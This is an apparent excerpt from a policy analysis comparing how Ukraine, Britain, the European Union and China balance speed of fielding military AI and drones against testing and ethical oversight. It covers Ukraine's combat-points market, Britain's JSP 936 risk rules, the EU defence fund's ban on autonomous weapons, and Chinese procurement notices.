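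In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. More than four months later, it still had not done so.

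## Do other governments avoid the trade-off between speed and oversight?

The Pentagon's difficulties may come partly from American laws, budgets and politics. Ukraine, Britain, the European Union and China also want military AI quickly, but they choose what to fund in different ways. If one of them fielded weapons fast while outsiders checked them thoroughly, Hegseth would find it harder to argue that such checks cause harmful delays.

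### Ukraine lets combat units choose

Brave1, a Ukrainian government agency for defence technology, runs an online market where military units order drones, jammers and ground robots. Since August 2025 units have been able to pay with "ePoints", which they earn mainly by hitting Russian targets. A unit uploads footage of each strike to Delta, the army's battlefield information network. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one case, the first came from the attacking drone and the second from a surveillance drone that filmed the body. If the hit is confirmed, the unit receives points and orders what it wants, and the state pays.

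The Guardian article *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* reports that the Ukrainian cabinet agrees on the value of each target. Ministers therefore decide which results matter most, while soldiers choose the products to achieve them.

| Result | Points when the market opened | Points later |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry soldier killed or badly wounded | 6 | 12 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 | 20 |
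| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Drone operator killed | Not published | 25 |
| Soldier captured with a drone | Not published | 120 |

United24 Media listed the Vampire, a heavy drone that carries a 15-kilogram warhead, at 43 points. At the earlier values, a unit that destroyed one tank and killed one soldier earned 46 points, enough for one Vampire. A unit that met only infantry needed eight casualties. After ministers doubled the reward for infantry in autumn 2025, it needed only four, assuming the drone's price stayed the same.

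Ukraine now keeps the values secret, but a point's approximate worth is public. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* reported in November 2026 that the National Guard had accumulated 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million. That is about $115 a point, so at 12 points an infantry casualty earns a unit nearly $1,400 of equipment. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that units earned 914,101 points in May, worth about $105 million at the same rate. This is consistent with Delo.ua's *Зброя за єБали на $1 млрд*, which puts purchases in the market's first year at $1 billion.

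The system is fast. The first unit to spend its points, the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, had its drones six days after ordering, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. By late January 2026, units had ordered 240,000 drones and received more than 160,000, with an average delivery time of ten days, according to the defence minister's figures in ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile. At a steady pace, 240,000 orders in six months is about 1,300 a day, so with ten-day deliveries only about 13,000 drones should have been outstanding, not nearly 80,000. Orders may have surged in January, or the average may leave out drones that hadn't yet arrived. Even so, the Pentagon can rarely supply anything in such numbers within six months of an order. By the following summer, the Ukrainian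 Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market using combat points* put total orders above half a million.

### What front-line feedback misses

Combat tests some things better than any test range, because ordinary soldiers use the drones in real weather against an enemy who is jamming them. A unit that wastes its points on a bad product also has fewer to spend next time. The Vampire was the most ordered bomber on the market in 2025 and caused the most casualties, according to Militarnyi's *VAMPIRE Bomber Drone Becomes the Most Effective Weapon on the Front Line*. The manufacturer, SkyFall, supplied these rankings, which are based on government data. They reflect popularity as well as quality, because a drone that thousands of crews fly will cause more casualties than a better one that few crews have.

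The points also record hits but not misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drones cost five points each, and that the first hits its target three times in ten and the second six times in ten. A unit that launches 20 of the first and a unit that launches ten of the second will both report six hits, and their footage will look equally good. The first unit will have spent 100 points and the second only 50, so the units have reason to notice the difference. Officials who want to know which drone works better would have to collect data on every launch.

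Confirming a hit also doesn't establish that the attack was lawful. In footage described by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Russian soldier throws his hands above his head and runs as the drone reaches him. He was probably panicking, but a reviewer who asks only whether he was hit need not consider whether he was trying to surrender. The published accounts mention no deduction for hitting the wrong person. However, ministers have made a capture worth ten times as much as a kill, partly because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. That gives units a strong reason to accept a surrender when they can.

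Units that score well get more drones and can then score more, which was described in The Independent as "kind of a self-reinforcing cycle". In May one special operations centre earned 11 percent of all points. The system sends equipment to skilled crews, but also to crews with more targets in front of them. A unit that holds a quiet sector well earns little, though it may badly need drones if the Russians attack there next. Brave1 has partly corrected for this by awarding points for useful work other than strikes, such as using an uncrewed vehicle for a supply run.

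The evidence that the rewards changed the fighting is weak. The Independent reports that participating units killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, and links the increase to the doubled reward. But the reward rose only that autumn, so it can't explain much of September's total. Changes in the fighting may instead have led to the higher reward. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, says ministers raised the reward for hitting infantry because Russia had pulled back its vehicles and was sending small groups of soldiers.

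Ministers can also reward the wrong thing. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, said in the Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that "just killing Russian infantry" won't be enough to win the war. He thought the most important part of Ukraine's current effort was expanding strikes deeper behind the front. Experts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, have warned NATO countries against relying on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, because Russian defences against them have become formidable. Units will keep choosing whatever earns points, so the market cannot correct either mistake by itself.

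Ukraine still requires some checks before purchase. Units can spend points only on equipment that the government has approved in advance. They can also spend their own money, and Brave1 lets them use it for products without an official stock code. In August 2026 it added custom orders for attack and interceptor drones, which units must also buy with their own money. A unit specifies the radio link, cameras, payload and other features, and manufacturers bid anonymously. If several bids have identical specifications, the lowest price wins automatically. A unit that then declines to buy must give a reason, as InternetUA's *Brave1 Market дозволив військовим замовляти дрони "під себе"* (2026) explains.

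Anonymous bidding protects well against favouritism, but it also prevents a unit from rejecting a manufacturer because its last batch of drones kept crashing. The anti-corruption procedure therefore excludes some of the front-line experience that the rest of the market relies on.

### Britain has a spending plan and detailed rules for AI

British ministers make more of the funding decisions centrally. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out £298 billion of spending over four years. It also introduces a rule that work on a new weapon can begin only when the ministry's most senior civil servant has judged that it is deliverable and fits within the total budget. Ministers had good reason for this rule, since 47 of the 49 major projects they inherited were late or over budget. They have also left money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated so that the armed forces can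 buy technology that has not been invented yet. This provides some of the flexibility that Pentagon officials wanted from one-time money, while keeping the spending inside the normal budget.

The best-known AI project in the plan is the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. For example, if a drone found a missile launcher, software could help a commander choose between an aircraft and artillery to destroy it. The UK Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for the system under the 2025 Strategic Defence Review. The 2026 plan includes £1.8 billion for it up to March 2030, and another £5.5 billion for the underlying networks.

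It is unclear how much of the £1.8 billion is new. Janes (2026) calls it "additional", but the ministry doesn't, so the sum may include the money promised in 2025. Soldiers used the web in an exercise in May 2026, but the ministry expects it to reach full capability only after 2030.

The plan's four dedicated AI projects come to £300 million, or about 0.1 percent of the total, although larger programmes contain much more AI. Over £5 billion goes to uncrewed and autonomous systems. To make room for them, ministers dropped two planned classes of warship, the Type 83 and Type 32, in favour of a mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels. They also abandoned the Multi-Role Strike Ship as "too complex". British ministers thus chose to give up "exquisite" weapons for drones, which Emil Michael had only raised as a possibility. Their choice was easier because the Type 83 and Type 32 were still concepts,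 so members of Parliament had no half-built ships to defend.

The plan may still be unaffordable. The industry body techUK notes that it depends on over £10 billion of efficiency savings, and the House of Lords Library reports that some politicians and defence experts doubt the funding is sufficient.

Britain has also sped up its buying. Since April 2026 it has bought software and AI through a three-month "fast lane". The previous average for contracts above £20 million was 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). Comparing the two figures exaggerates the improvement, because the old average includes ships and aircraft and the three months is a target.

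The safety rules came earlier, in November 2024, when the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) set requirements for all of its AI, from office software to weapons. Each use gets a risk rating that determines who must approve it. Uses with the two highest ratings, "severe" and "critical", need approval from one of the department's top two civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers. Those rated "major", the next level down, go to a department-wide committee, and the services and agencies can approve the rest themselves. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

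JSP 936 has no list of forbidden systems. Officials instead require "meaningful human control" and expect that designers can adapt almost any idea to provide it. This approach is more flexible than the bans campaigners want, and it relies heavily on the risk ratings.

The rating can understate the danger because officials base it on "residual" risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a targeting tool would be "severe" if left unsupervised, but only "moderate" if a trained reviewer catches its mistakes. The Army could then approve the tool itself. If tired reviewers accept nearly everything the tool proposes, the true risk is still severe, and no senior official has seen it. Under JSP 936, weapons get special attention and can be referred to a central policy unit, but that referral also depends on the level of risk. Before the Army claims the lower rating,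 testers could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, which would largely fix the problem.

JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but does not require it. It says these projects "should" have a mechanism for it, where "should" marks good practice and "must" marks a requirement. The ministry also described many of the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because it was still developing the tools needed to follow them.

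In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials described their progress as "formative". Each of 17 defence organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, but these officers do not test or certify systems. All 17 reported a shortage of qualified people. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also examines practical difficulties in applying JSP 936. The ministry has built a promising facility, the AI Model Arena, to test models in realistic missions and under attack, but CSIS points out that it has no permanent status and no settled way to pass its results to the people who monitor a model in service.

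The hardest case is a dangerous system that troops need at once. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record that its ethics advisers planned to discuss this in May 2024. In June 2026 ministers created Taskforce RAID, which has £100 million to deliver AI to troops in bursts of six to nine months. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has special "permissions and operating freedoms", but the investment plan doesn't specify whether these let it skip any part of JSP 936.

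### The European Union attaches its conditions to research money

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes from different countries to develop military technology together, but does not buy weapons for armies. Chomsky reports in *European Commission approves €1 billion EDF work programme* that the fund has a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, including €1 billion for 2026, and had supported 224 projects by the end of 2025. One of them is FaRADAI, a research project on AI that needs little training data and stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

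The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires applicants for funding to assess the ethics of their own proposals. The European Commission then screens each assessment with independent experts before signing a funding agreement, and can order a fuller review. It must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable, and it can write conditions for sensitive work into the agreement. The screening takes place while changing a design is still cheap, but the experts depend heavily on what applicants disclose.

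The regulation also bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" over the selection and engagement of targets in strikes against humans. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls this the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

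Four invented proposals illustrate the rule. A drone that finds and attacks soldiers on its own is ineligible, but the same drone is eligible if an operator knowingly chooses each target and can call off the attack. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones is also eligible, since it doesn't strike people. The fourth, a drone that hunts tanks on its own, is harder to classify. A tank has a crew, but the drone's designers could argue that it attacks vehicles and not humans. The regulation defines 24 terms but not "meaningful human control", so the Commission has considerable discretion in such cases.

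In December 2025 the EU amended the regulation to open the fund to Ukraine, but left the ethics screening and the weapons exclusion unchanged. Ukrainian companies can now seek EU money for drones that front-line units have tried, as long as they accept a condition that Ukraine's own market does not impose. The Commission also adopted its topics for the 2026 calls in December and amended them in February. The exclusion applies to every call because it is in the regulation.

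The fund's basic rate covers at most 20 percent of the cost of building a prototype but up to 80 percent of the cost of testing and certifying one. In the United States, by contrast, a manager short of money can save by cutting tests. European companies must show that at least two countries intend to buy the result before they receive money for a prototype.

It is hard to tell how strictly the Commission applies the ethics rules. There appears to be no public record of a proposal being rejected under the autonomous weapons exclusion, and ENAAT, a network of campaigners, requested the screening documents in *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*. A lack of rejections could mean that companies obey the rule and don't propose excluded weapons, or that the Commission interprets it generously. Even a strict Commission could not stop a member state from developing an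 excluded weapon with its own money.

### What China's procurement notices show

China publishes no equivalent of the American budget documents, but its military advertises some purchases and announces the winners. In 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University studied 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, drawn from more than 66,000 public procurement records. The buyers wanted autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, equipment that predicts when machines will fail, and software for electronic warfare, training and target recognition. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than large state-owned arms makers.

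In 2025, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, also of Georgetown, reported a similar pattern in 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies from outside the traditional defence industry, although state-owned groups remained the leading individual winners.

These studies complicate Michael's claim that the Communist Party can simply direct its AI industry to build what it wants. The Party may have that power, but the military also holds ordinary competitions that young private companies can win. American officials who want more start-ups in defence are pursuing a goal that China has already partly achieved.

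The private share is probably smaller than the notices suggest. The military is least likely to advertise contracts for its most secret weapons, which it is also most likely to award to state-owned companies. The researchers also count contracts instead of adding up their value, so a $20,000 software licence counts as much as a $50 million command system.

The notices are even weaker evidence of whether anything works. A request for bids doesn't prove that anyone delivered the product. In 2025, for example, Reuters reported on a Chinese military tender for AI robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but could not establish whether anyone had filled it. Award notices name winners, so they show little about which projects officials refused, and they omit later test results. A company may also call an ordinary product "intelligent" because buyers want AI.

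Internal checks appear to have failed in Chinese procurement more broadly. In 2023 the military department that buys equipment asked the public to report corruption going back to 2017. Li Shangfu, who had led the department for most of that time before becoming defence minister, was expelled from the Party for bribery in 2024. The case shows that Party investigators can punish a powerful procurement official, but they answer to the same leadership as the military and publish little of what they find.

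China's diplomats have supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and they define such weapons very narrowly. Outsiders can't learn from the notices whether Chinese buyers require a person to approve strikes.

### Fast fielding with independent checks

| | Ukraine | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main criterion | Confirmed results in combat | Military need within an affordable total | Legal eligibility, then competitive scoring | Whatever each notice specifies |
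| Who applies it | Combat units, using values agreed by the cabinet | Ministers and senior officials | The European Commission and outside experts | Military units and state-owned companies |
| Funded | Vampire drone | Digital Targeting Web | FaRADAI | Autonomous vehicles, among others |
| Refused or cut | Products that no unit orders; no public list | Multi-Role Strike Ship | No public example under the weapons exclusion | No refusals visible in award notices |
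| Testing | Mostly in combat, after approval for the points catalogue | Required by JSP 936; the test arena is not permanent | Up to 80 percent of costs at the basic rate | Results not public |
| Human control | No published condition for earning points | Required by policy | Required by law for lethal weapons that strike people | Unknown |

None of the four has publicly shown that it can combine speed with oversight. Ukraine has the best evidence of speed, and it makes units prove their strikes before rewarding them, but that proof doesn't show whether the weapon is reliable. The European Union has the firmest rule and outside experts to apply it, but it funds only development and leaves fielding to its members. Britain has tried to write both aims into one system, but its fast-track route is less than a year old, and officials admit that they lack the staff to apply the AI rules fully.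 China may be fast, but outsiders can't see what checks are in place.

The Ukrainian case is also hard to copy. Ukrainians are fighting for their country's survival, so they can reasonably accept weapons that a country at peace would send back. Most of what they buy is cheap and used once, and when a drone fails, the crew can launch another. But a fault in Britain's Digital Targeting Web could mislead every headquarters that uses it. The European Union is at the other extreme, since it can safely turn down a proposal when no soldier is waiting for the result.

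Ukraine could still add a strong independent check without slowing its deliveries. The 299 failure-free trials needed to show 99 percent reliability might take a month on a test range. Ukrainian officials say their drones killed or disabled more than 35,200 Russians in April 2026, or over 1,100 a day. Analysts find such totals hard to confirm, but even a tenth of that number would give testers more than 100 real uses a day. If units logged every launch, including misses and mistaken targets, and analysts outside the chain of command studied the records, the government could find an unreliable drone within days and remove it from the market. Units would need some protection, because few crews will report hitting the wrong person if they lose points for it.

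Britain will have a chance to show results sooner. The ministry has to report to Parliament on its investment plan every year, starting by July 2027. Its reports could include how long each AI purchase took, who tested the product and how often testers rejected a product.
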